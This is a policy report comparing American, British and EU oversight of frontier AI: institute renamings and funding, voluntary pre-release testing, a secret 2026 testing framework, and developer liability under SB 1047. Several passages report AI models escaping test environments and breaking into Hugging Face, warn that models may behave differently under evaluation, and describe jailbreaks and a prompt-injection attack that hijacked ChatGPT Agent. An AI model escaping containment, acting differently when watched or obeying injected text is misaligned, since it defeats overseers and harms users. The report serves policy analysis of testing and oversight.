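In February 2025, days after refusing to sign the Paris summit statement, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said it would concentrate on risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Its research on extreme risks continued. According to the trade association techUK (2025), the institute's agenda that May still included keeping AI under meaningful human control and studying whether AI could manipulate public opinion. The institute now lists safeguards, alignment and control among its research areas. The 2024 paper was mainly about extreme risks, so by its standard the change did little harm.

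The American institute had a harder 2025. The administration left it out of the Paris summit. In February, Axios' *NIST prepares to cut AI Safety Institute, CHIPS staff* (2025) described it as "gutted" by expected dismissals. By late May, it had narrowly escaped major cuts, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025). In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). A press release listed on the Commerce Department's *AI Safety Institute* page called the renamed center "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science".

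On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an order making "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). CAISI changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). This second change was mostly in vocabulary. The duties on the center's web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, closely follow those that SSTI, a nonprofit that tracks science policy, recorded in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

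### Retreat or continuity

In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the 2025 renaming as "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Much of the technical work has continued. The old institute announced a research partnership with the company Scale AI in February 2025, and the partnership continued through both renamings. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes its first product, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve harmless or harmful ends. The government chose the subject. In November 2026, the center also published draft guidance on measuring "uplift", the help a model gives people beyond what they already know, and invited comments until 22 February 2027, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for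 Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

The argument that this was a retreat rests on the center's remit, which requires it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Bengio and his co-authors wanted governments to prepare for the largest risks well before they appeared, and a danger that nobody has yet demonstrated is hard to fit within that remit. The difference has narrowed since models began escaping from test environments. NIST has now published practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation, a subject that might have looked speculative in 2025.

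On balance, the renaming in 2025 narrowed the center's purpose but left most of its testing intact. Leadership turnover in 2026 did more damage. In April, the center's director left within days of being hired. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns* (2026). The head of NIST has since also run the center.

In a letter of 26 June, Senator Budd's office (2026) asked the White House about reports that officials had told the center to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. One of the letter's two recipients, national cyber director Sean Cairncross, was among the officials who had given the instruction, according to *Wall Street Journal* reporting relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

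Since mid-June the center has released assessments of two models from the Chinese company Z.ai, an account of joint work with the British institute, and guidance for evaluators. The Associated Press was therefore too broad when it reported in November that the center had "stopped publishing its research" (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). Still, the halt conflicts with the administration's own plans. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* measures the center's performance by the number of evaluation reports it publishes, with eight planned for 2027 if Congress grants the extra money and four if it doesn't.

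The center may also be losing its independence. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political staff could soften findings to suit the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and money.

### Expertise

Britain has gone furthest in hiring. Its institute has more than 100 technical staff and has tested more than 30 advanced models, according to the 2025–26 annual report of DSIT, the science department it belongs to. Recruits include senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Evaluators in other countries also use Inspect, the institute's open-source testing software. DSIT is judging its own work when it calls the institute the world's leading government capability in its field, but it is hard to name a stronger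 one.

NIST had 93 posts for all its AI work in 2026, only some of them at the center. The administration wants to add 34, including specialists in offensive hacking. The most senior new researchers would earn $169,279 a year. Leading AI companies pay experienced researchers several times as much, so the center must rely on people who want to do public service or who expect to leave after a few years.

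The EU AI Office had more than 125 staff by 2025, but comparing its size with that of Britain's institute is misleading because the Office also promotes AI in European industry, coordinates national regulators and drafts guidance. Many of its staff are lawyers and policy officials. It buys outside help for some technical work. In 2025 the Commission offered contracts worth about €9 million for help assessing risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

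### Authority to act

Neither the British institute nor the American center has a legal right to examine a model. Britain's AI Security Institute is a research organisation within a ministry, and its access depends on agreements with developers. The Labour Party promised in 2024 to put binding rules on the companies building the most powerful models, but Parliament has passed no such law. When the Trump administration temporarily stopped American companies from giving the institute early access to their models in the autumn of 2026, British officials had no power to require it.

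CAISI also works through voluntary agreements, and other federal agencies now have a role in testing. On 2 June 2026 Trump ordered the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. Those agencies also decide which models count as "covered frontier models". People familiar with the matter told the *Journal* that some officials believed the order gave a new group work the center was already doing. The order also split responsibility among more agencies without giving any of them the power to compel a test, though there is a reasonable argument for involving the NSA, which knows far more about foreign hackers than NIST does.

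On 25 June the House science committee advanced a bill by Jay Obernolte that would put the center into law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). A statute would make the center harder to close but would not by itself give it the right to inspect anything. The SAFE AI draft would go much further by placing government evaluators inside the companies.

The EU AI Office is the only one of these bodies backed by legal powers. Under the AI Act it can demand documents from providers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself, with access to source code if necessary. The Commission can then require a provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and since August 2026 it can impose fines. These powers cover much of the authority the scientists wanted, but officials may not be able to use them quickly. They will normally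 ask for information first, evaluate the model if the answers are inadequate, and only then demand changes. A model that was breaking into other companies' computers could do a lot of harm in that time.

### Money

Axios suggested in 2025 that the center's resources would be a better guide to the administration's priorities than its name. By that test, safety has gained very little. The center still receives $10 million a year, as it did when the scientists called for far greater funding in 2024, and inflation has made that amount worth less. The Associated Press puts this at about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, which would make the British budget roughly $80 million. The Commission planned about €46 million for the AI Office when the office was founded.

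OpenAI alone spent $6.7 billion on research and development in the first half of 2025, or

$6.7 billion ÷ 181 days ≈ $37 million a day.

At that rate, OpenAI would spend the American center's annual budget in about six and a half hours and the British institute's in just over two days. The company has grown since then, so the gap is probably wider now.

Testing a model costs far less than building one, so an examiner doesn't need to spend as much as a developer, but its budget still affects what its tests can find. In July 2026 the British institute warned that cheap tests can understate a model's hacking ability, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). A model that fails to break into a network in an hour might succeed with a hundred times the computing power, so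 an institute that can afford only the shorter test could accurately report that the model failed and still miss what it can do.

The administration has asked Congress to add $16 million to the center's base of $11 million in the 2027 fiscal year, even though its budget would cut NIST as a whole from $1.85 billion to $854 million. *NIST Budget Update*, a June presentation by Gates and Szakal (2026), gives the center's new total as $28 million instead of $27 million. Congress had not decided at that point. Either amount would be about a third of what Britain spends. Obernolte thinks the center needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the center more money and support, so industry opposition doesn't seem to be the main obstacle.

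### International bodies

Governments agreed at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to link their institutes, and the US departments of Commerce and State hosted the network's first meeting in San Francisco that November. Its founding members included Britain, the EU, Japan, Kenya and Singapore, but not China, which has its own equivalent body. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, so it too dropped "safety" from its name. The members compare testing methods and publish shared practices. This is useful groundwork, since countries would struggle to agree on a limit for dangerous capabilities if their laboratories measured them differently. But the network has not negotiated any such limit, and it cannot bind its members.

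The International AI Safety Report similarly lays groundwork by summarizing the evidence. Governments at Bletchley Park commissioned it, and the British institute provides its secretariat. Its first full edition came out in January 2025 and its second in February 2026. The United States declined to endorse the second, although endorsement would have committed it to very little, because the report recommends no particular policy. The refusal is discouraging because a government that will not endorse a summary of the evidence is unlikely to be close to signing a treaty based on it.

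The United Nations has a separate body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity and write annual reports, which may inform policy but not prescribe it. The panel doesn't deal with military uses. The Assembly approved the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. The panel has a broader mandate from the world's governments than the institutes' network, and China takes part. But it has no laboratory or access to unreleased models, so it depends on evidence that institutes and companies choose to share.

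The American center's remit runs counter to what the scientists wanted on this point, since one of its duties is to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". It can still work with allies on testing, as it does with Britain, but its staff would be in an awkward position if those allies proposed common binding rules.

### Scores

| | Expertise | Authority to act swiftly | Funding | Support for international agreements | Score and match |
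|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Strong | No legal powers | About $80 million a year | Strong on shared evidence and testing | Voluntary, partial |
| United States | Real, but thinly staffed | No legal powers | $10 million a year, unchanged since 2024 | Technical cooperation only; opposes foreign regulation | Voluntary, partial; bills pending, partial |
| European Union | Moderate, with outside help | Strong powers, probably slow | About €46 million planned at founding | Enforces common rules in 27 countries | Binding and in force, partial |

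The United States partly meets the recommendation, but only because of the center's expertise and its joint work with other institutes. If the center lost many more staff, the United States would meet the recommendation in name only.

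## Testing before release and access for outside evaluators

In a 2024 paper, Bengio, Song and colleagues called on regulators to make frontier developers give external auditors on-site, white-box and fine-tuning access "from the start of model development". They thought governments should not settle for reports on "voluntary or underspecified model evaluations shortly before deployment". They also wanted risk assessments to have "enforceable consequences". American and British officials have since tested dozens of models, but only with the developers' permission.

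### Why the kind of access matters

Querying a finished model shows an evaluator only how it responds. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, so a refusal may hide an ability that someone who stole the model could restore. An auditor with fine-tuning access can train the model to stop refusing and then measure its dangerous abilities.

Song and colleagues warned that advanced systems might behave differently under evaluation. An auditor with white-box access, who can read a model's internal activity, has some chance of noticing this. Auditors on site can also watch how a company runs its own tests. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during one of the company's own tests, and an examination just before release would have come too late to prevent it.

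The time available matters as well. The scientists described current evaluations as spot-checks, which can show that a model has a dangerous ability but cannot reliably rule it out. Suppose a model can break into a certain network once in every 100 attempts, and each attempt is independent. If testers have time for 100 attempts, the probability that they see no success is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37,

so they would miss the ability more than a third of the time. With 500 attempts the probability falls to about 0.7%. A criminal group with a few weeks and a stolen model could make thousands.

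### The voluntary agreements

On 29 August 2024, the U.S. AI Safety Institute signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to each company's major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute also planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies. The memoranda are not legally binding (Jackson 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*). According to the Congressional Research Service, they also did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include other frontier companies.

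Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed similar agreements in May 2026. By then the center had renegotiated its earlier agreements to fit Commerce Secretary Lutnick's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Meta was not part of either round.

ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (2026) reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations and that the agreements allow classified testing. Developers also supply some models with their safeguards reduced or removed. CAISI can learn from these versions much of what it would learn from fine-tuning, but the developers prepare them, so its staff cannot train the models further to investigate their own suspicions. According to Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind,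 Microsoft and xAI*, the agreements are meant to encourage voluntary product improvements. A company that disagrees with a finding can therefore release the model unchanged.

### Two tests with published results

The American and British institutes published their first joint test, of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 19 November 2024. It covered biology, hacking, software development and the strength of the model's safeguards. Staff from both institutes tested the model before release for what they called a limited period, but did not give the number of days. They reported the model's performance on tasks but not its internal workings.

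Claude solved 13 of 40 public hacking challenges, one fewer than the best comparison model. The British institute also used its own tasks, and on those it rated as suitable for a cybersecurity apprentice, Claude succeeded 36% of the time, compared with 29% for the best comparison model. Publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, defeated Claude's safeguards in most of the American tests.

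Anthropic received the findings before it released the model on 22 October 2024, and the public saw them four weeks after the release. The institutes did not judge whether the model was safe to release, and no release condition depended on their results. This was probably harmless because the model's hacking skills were modest, but the same procedure would give little protection against a model with stronger skills.

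A 2025 test of ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a web browser and other software on a user's behalf, had more effect. Early access that July helped the American center's staff understand the system, and they then attacked the released version. They found two previously unknown security flaws. OpenAI's engineers at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but the center combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent through malicious text. The combined attack worked about half the time. It let an attacker control the agent's computer for a session and impersonate the user on websites the user had logged in to. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

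The British institute had meanwhile been attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse since May 2025. OpenAI gave it versions of models without the usual refusals, explained how the safeguards worked, and let it switch individual safeguards on and off. The institute sent more than a dozen reports of weaknesses, and OpenAI changed its safeguards in response. These several months of repeated testing with deep access are the closest either government is publicly known to have come to the kind of testing the scientists recommended. However, OpenAI published the account itself, so it could choose what to include.

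### Executive Order 14409

The administration's main addition to these agreements is an order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Its third section sets up the following process:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA develop a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities, and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
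2. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development is above the threshold. The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials.
3. The developer of a covered model can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together select those partners, who use their early access to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

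The agencies had 60 days to do this, until 1 August. An earlier draft of the order would have given the government 90 days with each model.

The order counts the 30 days back from the date on which trusted partners receive the model. Breaking Defense (2026) described them as coming before publication, which is later. If a developer planned to give a model to a group of banks and power companies on 1 March 2027 and to everyone else on 1 April, the government's access could begin on 30 January, two months before the public release. The 30 days is a maximum and the order sets no minimum, so a developer could offer three days and still be taking part.

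Breaking Defense also reported that companies could not opt out of the NSA's oversight. This is true of the designation, since the director can decide that a model is covered without the company's consent. But the order does not require a company to hand the model over early.

The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) supported the order because it would give the government an "early look" at powerful models. The Congressional Research Service said this early access could fall short if major developers declined to take part, officials defined covered models too narrowly, or the review was too brief to find the risks. It also warned that a federal store of sensitive details about models would attract hackers.

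The definition is already narrow because the benchmark measures only hacking. The scientists also wanted auditors to look for self-replication, large-scale persuasion, weapons development and help with pandemic pathogens. The definition would not cover a model that could guide an amateur through growing a dangerous virus but was mediocre at hacking, so the center's own agreements would have to cover it.

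### Pressure without a legal duty

The order states that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of models. Just Security, a website on national security law, argued that Trump could not lawfully have imposed such a system without statutory authority, and that courts would quickly block an attempt.

Events that month made the process look less voluntary. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force two Anthropic models off the market. Two weeks later OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it would release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, and said it had shared their names with officials. OpenAI did not think this kind of process "should become the long-term default", according to the risk-analysis firm RANE (2026). The administration cleared a broad release on 8 July, so the request delayed general access by at least 12 days.

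The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, in *What Should Be Done* (2026), and the left-leaning Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), both called the order a de facto preapproval regime. The Center accepted that the action against Anthropic might have been legitimate, but its main worry was that a president could use an unwritten power over releases to favour friendly companies.

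They are probably right about how companies experience the process. A developer that has just seen a competitor lose its product has a strong reason to agree to a request. But the pressure comes from what officials might do under other laws and does not depend on test results. OpenAI waited without any published finding that GPT-5.6 was dangerous. The scientists wanted consequences to follow from evidence about a model, and outsiders cannot tell whether that happened in this case.

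### The unpublished framework

The agencies finished the voluntary framework on time. An official confirmed this on 3 August but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). The next day, White House staff went through it with selected companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would receive the details. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the text was still secret on 10 September.

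Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that litigates against abuses of executive power, asked for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act in August and sued four government bodies on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) set out the group's case that the executive was deciding which companies could release products, and which customers could have them first, without oversight from Congress or the public.

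The government answered within two weeks with 132 pages, nearly all of them blacked out. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found little in them beyond the names of two officials involved. In September, Protect Democracy and the government agreed on a narrower request, but the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director refused it on 30 October, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

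The refusal came with an index of the withheld records. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), the framework is a seven-page document dated 31 July. Another record is a seven-page May draft of an executive order, which the government cites as its record on legal authority. The other 28 records, dated 25 June to 17 September, are mostly emails telling AI companies which partners may have a covered model before release. Officials were therefore approving partners more than a month before they finished the framework. The earliest email dates from the day before OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6.

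Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the refusal in the documents it reviewed a week later. The government still had not disclosed what the framework requires, which companies take part or which models it covers.

### The case for secrecy

Some of the arguments for secrecy are strong. A published hacking test would soon lose its value, because developers could train their models on the answers, either deliberately or accidentally by collecting them from the web. It would also show foreign intelligence services which attacks American officials fear most. Companies want confidentiality too, because they hand over unreleased products. The government says it drew the lists of trusted partners from developers' confidential customer lists, and that disclosing the withheld material could cause "grave damage to national security".

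These reasons apply to test questions, model details and customer names, but much less to procedure, such as how a developer learns that its model is covered, what officials may do with the model, and whether the developer can challenge a decision. Tech Policy Press accepted that some technical detail should stay classified. It suggested that officials keep the benchmark secret but publish a rough screen, based on computing power or capability, so developers would know whether to expect a review. Such a screen would reveal nothing about individual tests.

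Secrecy also gives some companies an advantage over others, because a small company cannot prepare for rules it has not read. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that the officials' preview had largely left out open-source developers, and that a coalition of groups from left and right wanted the text published. Allied governments have a similar difficulty, since it was still unclear in mid-October whether the framework stopped companies from sharing models with other countries, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions*.

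### One agency as author and judge

Under the order, the NSA helps write the benchmark and set the threshold, and its director then decides which models are above it. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) pointed out that the order gives this decision to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as NIST. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that having one agency both set the standard and apply it leaves nobody outside to catch mistakes.

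The benchmark could overstate a model's abilities and needlessly cost a company weeks of sales, or understate them and let a dangerous model be released without the extra review. In either case, the people who designed the test would also have to notice the error. As a partial check, the order requires the director to consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and CISA. But all of them work for the president, and the Brennan Center (2026) doubts that CISA has the capacity for its share of the work.

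The Federation proposes to use federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centers have secure premises and don't depend on developers' money. NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners, and the agencies would keep the final decision. This would be a real improvement, and its cost would be modest because the centers already hold government contracts. However, the centers would be more independent of industry than of government. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, sponsors several of them, and those centers might hesitate to tell the department that its benchmark was wrong.

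### Outside evaluators in practice

Private evaluators have also relied on invitations from developers. METR, the nonprofit that later studied the Hugging Face breach, tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in the weeks before its release in August 2025. OpenAI let METR read the model's reasoning, which most customers cannot see, and answered questions about how it had trained the model. METR concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to pose a catastrophic risk through the dangers METR examined, such as sabotage or the model copying itself to other computers. METR also disclosed that OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve the report before publication. There is no sign that they changed the conclusion, but a regulator would not normally give a company the right to approve an audit.

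Developers that sign the safety and security chapter of the European code of practice promise to use independent evaluators, whereas the AI Act lets them do all the testing themselves. The code suggests 20 working days as enough time for most evaluations. Under the code, evaluators should get versions of the model with few safeguards and, where appropriate, access to the model's internal activity and reasoning. The developer must send the evaluators' reports to the AI Office.

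A developer can skip outside evaluation if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it has searched early and openly and found no qualified evaluator. The first exception saves effort on minor updates. Developers could come to use the second routinely, because few organisations can test a frontier model for biological or hacking risks, and some of them already work for the developers.

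The AI Office can evaluate a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, only when a company's documents are not enough to judge compliance or when it is investigating a systemic risk.

No US state law requires developers to let outsiders test their models. A large developer in California can lawfully disclose that it used no outside evaluators, and the Illinois auditors will only read documents.

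| Who tests | Access | How long | Whether results bind |
|---|---|---|---|
| External auditors, as the scientists proposed | On-site, white-box and fine-tuning | From the start of development | Yes |
| American center, by agreement | Models before and after release, some with reduced safeguards | No published period | No |
| American agencies under the June 2026 order | Covered models; detailed terms secret | Up to 30 days before trusted partners receive the model | Not legally |
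| British institute, by agreement | Varies; OpenAI supplied models without refusals and details of safeguards | No fixed period; several months with OpenAI | No |
| Independent evaluators under the EU code | Versions with few safeguards, and internals where appropriate | About 20 working days suggested | No, but the AI Office sees the reports |
| EU AI Office | The model and, if necessary, its source code | No fixed period | Yes; the Commission can require changes or withdrawal |
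| Illinois auditors, from 2028 | Unredacted documents, not the model | Once a year | No, but the developer must publish a summary |

### Scores

The United States and Britain are both rated "voluntary" with a partial match. Their evaluators come from outside the companies and sometimes get more than ordinary access, but they have no right to it and usually become involved late in development. The FRONTIER Act, which would use independent verifiers, is rated "pending" with a partial match. The SAFE AI draft, which would place government evaluators inside companies, is closer to what the scientists recommended than any measure now in force, but nobody has introduced it as a bill.

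In the European Union, the AI Office's power to examine models is rated "binding and in force", and the code's provision for outside evaluators is rated "voluntary". Both are partial matches for the scientists' recommendation. California's rules are "binding and in force", and New York's are "pending". Both are nominal matches because they regulate only what developers disclose about outside testing. Illinois's rules are also "pending", and they are a nominal match because the auditors will not examine the models themselves.

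## Developer liability for catastrophic harm

British and American testers can warn a company that its model is dangerous but cannot make it act on the warning. A company might act if it expected to pay for the damage. In their 2024 paper, Bengio, Song and colleagues asked regulators to clarify how existing liability law applies to AI, and to hold developers and owners of frontier systems accountable for harms they could reasonably foresee and prevent.

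The request explicitly includes harms that foreseeably arise from deploying powerful systems "whose behavior they cannot predict". A company that releases such a system can foresee that something may go badly wrong, even if it can't foresee what. Without the quoted words, a developer could argue that the harm was unforeseeable because nobody can predict exactly what a model will do. The scientists also wanted governments to hold developers liable if their safety claims later proved false.

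### Negligence, strict liability and a duty of care

Suppose an attacker with modest skills uses a frontier model to break into the control systems of a regional power grid. The blackout lasts three days, kills 40 people and causes $2 billion in damage. The police never find the attacker, so the victims sue the developer.

Most claims over accidents rest on negligence. The victims would have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused their losses. They would have a good case if the developer had found in testing that the model could attack power grids and had released it without safeguards. They would probably lose if the developer had tested thoroughly and used the best safeguards known, and the attacker had bypassed them in a way nobody anticipated. The developer would also argue that the attacker's crime was the real cause. Courts are less likely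 to accept this when the risk of that crime is what made the developer's conduct careless.

Under strict liability, victims would have to show that the model caused the harm, but not that the developer was careless. American courts apply this rule to a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting, and a version of it to defective products, where victims must still prove a defect. The courts have not settled whether an AI model is a product.

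A duty of care, the obligation to take reasonable care, is one element of negligence. The grid victims may never have used the model, so the developer could deny owing them this duty. A legislature can settle the point by writing the duty into a statute, as senators discussed in 2026. It can also let a public official, such as an attorney general, enforce the duty by suing a developer that skipped its tests, even if no one has attacked a grid.

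The scientists asked for a standard close to ordinary negligence. The Future of Life Institute, in *Implementing the Senate AI Roadmap* (2024), went further and recommended strict liability for the most advanced general-purpose systems, arguing that reasonable care cannot remove risks that nobody can anticipate. For somewhat less capable systems, it wanted courts to presume negligence unless the developer could show otherwise.

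### The economic case and its limits

A developer collects the revenue from an early release, while strangers bear most of the cost of a blackout. Suppose extra testing and safeguards would cost $20 million and cut the chance of the $2 billion blackout from 2% to 0.5%. The expected saving is

(0.02 − 0.005) × $2 billion = $30 million,

so the precaution is worth its price. A developer that will never pay for a blackout saves $20 million by leaving the precaution out, whereas one that expects to pay has a reason to take it. Officials don't have to know which tests work best, which is useful when companies understand their models better than any regulator does.

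The calculation changes if the developer cannot pay. A company with $500 million in assets can't lose more than that, so the precaution saves it only

0.015 × $500 million = $7.5 million,

and skipping it is profitable again. The worst catastrophes would bankrupt any developer. Compulsory insurance would help up to the insured amount, and insurers would have a reason to inspect their customers, but they would struggle to price an event that has never happened. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, has proposed punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have been much worse, while the company can still pay.

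Causation is another obstacle. An attacker may split the work among several models and leave no record of which did what. Even perfect records might not be enough. Suppose the attacker had a 10% chance of success without the model and a 15% chance with it. Of every 15 successful attacks, 10 would have succeeded anyway, so the probability that the model made the difference in any one of them is

5 ÷ 15 ≈ 33%.

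Civil courts usually ask whether the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. If a model increased the number of successful attacks by half, it would account for only a third of them, so the victims would lose every case under this test.

Several companies may also share the blame, such as the developer, a firm that adapted the model and the supplier of the grid's software. The Future of Life Institute favours joint and several liability, under which victims can recover full damages from any one of these companies, which can then seek contributions from the others. This protects victims when one company is insolvent, but a rich developer could end up paying for its customer's mistake.

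Critics also fear that liability would discourage developers from publishing model weights. Once the weights are published, a developer can't monitor users, withdraw the model or restore safeguards that someone has removed. If it had to pay for every misuse, it might stop publishing, and the academics and small companies that build on free models would suffer. This is a strong objection to strict liability but a weaker one to negligence, under which a court would ask whether publishing a particular model was reasonable, as it would be for most models. Liability is partly meant to discourage developers from publishing a model that can help an amateur black out a region.

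### What SB 1047 would have required

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, three months before the scientists' paper appeared in *Science*. The final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of computing to train, along with expensive adaptations of them. Their developers would have had to:

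- protect the model from theft and misuse, including by sophisticated attackers;
- be able to shut down the model and every copy they controlled;
- write and follow a safety protocol specific enough for an outsider to check;
- take reasonable care to keep the model from posing an unreasonable risk of "critical harm";
- assess the model before release, and not release it if such a risk remained;
- take reasonable care to ensure that investigators could trace the model's actions, and resulting critical harms, back to it.

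"Critical harm" included a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, if the model carried out the attack or gave precise instructions for it. The blackout in the example would qualify, unless an ordinary person could reasonably have found the same information elsewhere.

The Attorney General could have sued for damages, including punitive damages, and for a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, or up to 30% for a later violation. For a model with $1 billion of training compute, those limits would have been $100 million and $300 million. The bill did not expressly let victims sue under it, but it left their rights under other laws intact. A developer's breach of the bill might have helped victims sue for negligence, because California courts can presume negligence when someone breaks a safety law.

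Two of its provisions addressed the objections about causation and insolvency. The tracing duty would have made it easier to link an attack to a model. If a company had placed its model in a poorly funded subsidiary to avoid liability, a court could have made the related companies pay as well.

### The August amendments

Wiener narrowed the bill in August 2024. Nathan Calvin, who worked for one of its sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, summarized the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. He wrote that developers would only have to take "reasonable care", the most common standard in existing negligence law, instead of giving "reasonable assurance" of safety. The amendments also removed the threat of perjury charges over compliance statements, dropped a planned regulator called the Frontier Model Division, and exempted anyone who spent less than $10 million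 adapting an existing model from a developer's duties.

The most important change barred the Attorney General from seeking penalties from developers unless a violation had caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Anthropic had asked for enforcement to focus on actual harm. In the grid example, a developer that skipped its tests would have faced no fine until an attack happened or was about to. The Attorney General could still have asked a court for an injunction, but Calvin acknowledged that the bar for one was high. The change made the insolvency problem worse by removing early fines, which can deter a company that could never pay for the disaster itself.

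### Scientists on both sides

Three of the 2024 paper's co-authors campaigned for SB 1047. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, called it the "bare minimum for effective regulation". They pointed out that it required no licence, imposed no strict liability and relied on companies to assess their own risks. According to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024), Hinton also signed a statement of support from AI company employees, as did Jan Leike, a former head of safety research at OpenAI, and xAI's head of legal. OpenAI opposed the bill. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Newsom after the amendments that its benefits probably outweighed its costs.

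The best-known scientific critic was Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who argued in Fortune (2024) that the bill would stifle open-source development and hamper academic research. Bengio (2024) replied that the bill was a "light touch and measured first step". Andrew Ng, who founded the Google Brain research team, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief scientist, also opposed the bill (Fortune, 2024).

Li wrote before the August amendments, which addressed part of her objection by exempting anyone who spent less than $10 million adapting a model, as nearly all academics would. Her point about open release still had some force, because developers would have had to take reasonable care over modified copies as well as the original. A company that published its weights would have had to consider how easily others could remove the safeguards.

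Other opponents thought the law should target the people who misuse AI. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) objected that the bill "regulates model development instead of misuse". Criminal law can already punish the attacker, but that doesn't compensate the victims of a blackout if the attacker has vanished or has no money.

### The veto and what SB 53 left out

The Assembly passed SB 1047 by 49 votes to 15, according to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, and the Senate gave final approval on 29 August. Newsom vetoed it a month later. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which might give the public "a false sense of security" while smaller, specialised models became just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a system operated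 in a high-risk setting and applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of large systems. He wanted rules based on an empirical analysis of where AI was heading.

Newsom's first objection was reasonable, and the incidents of 2026 have strengthened it, since less capable models have contributed to attacks. But it is an argument for covering more models, and a year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. His second objection fits catastrophic misuse poorly, because an attacker could plan the blackout with a general-purpose chatbot that nobody had deployed at a power station. He did not object to liability itself. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe and wanted "severe consequences for bad actors".

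SB 53 did not include liability for catastrophic harm. Transformer's *SB 53 might actually pass* called the bill SB 1047's "watered-down successor" and described such liability as the earlier bill's most controversial provision.

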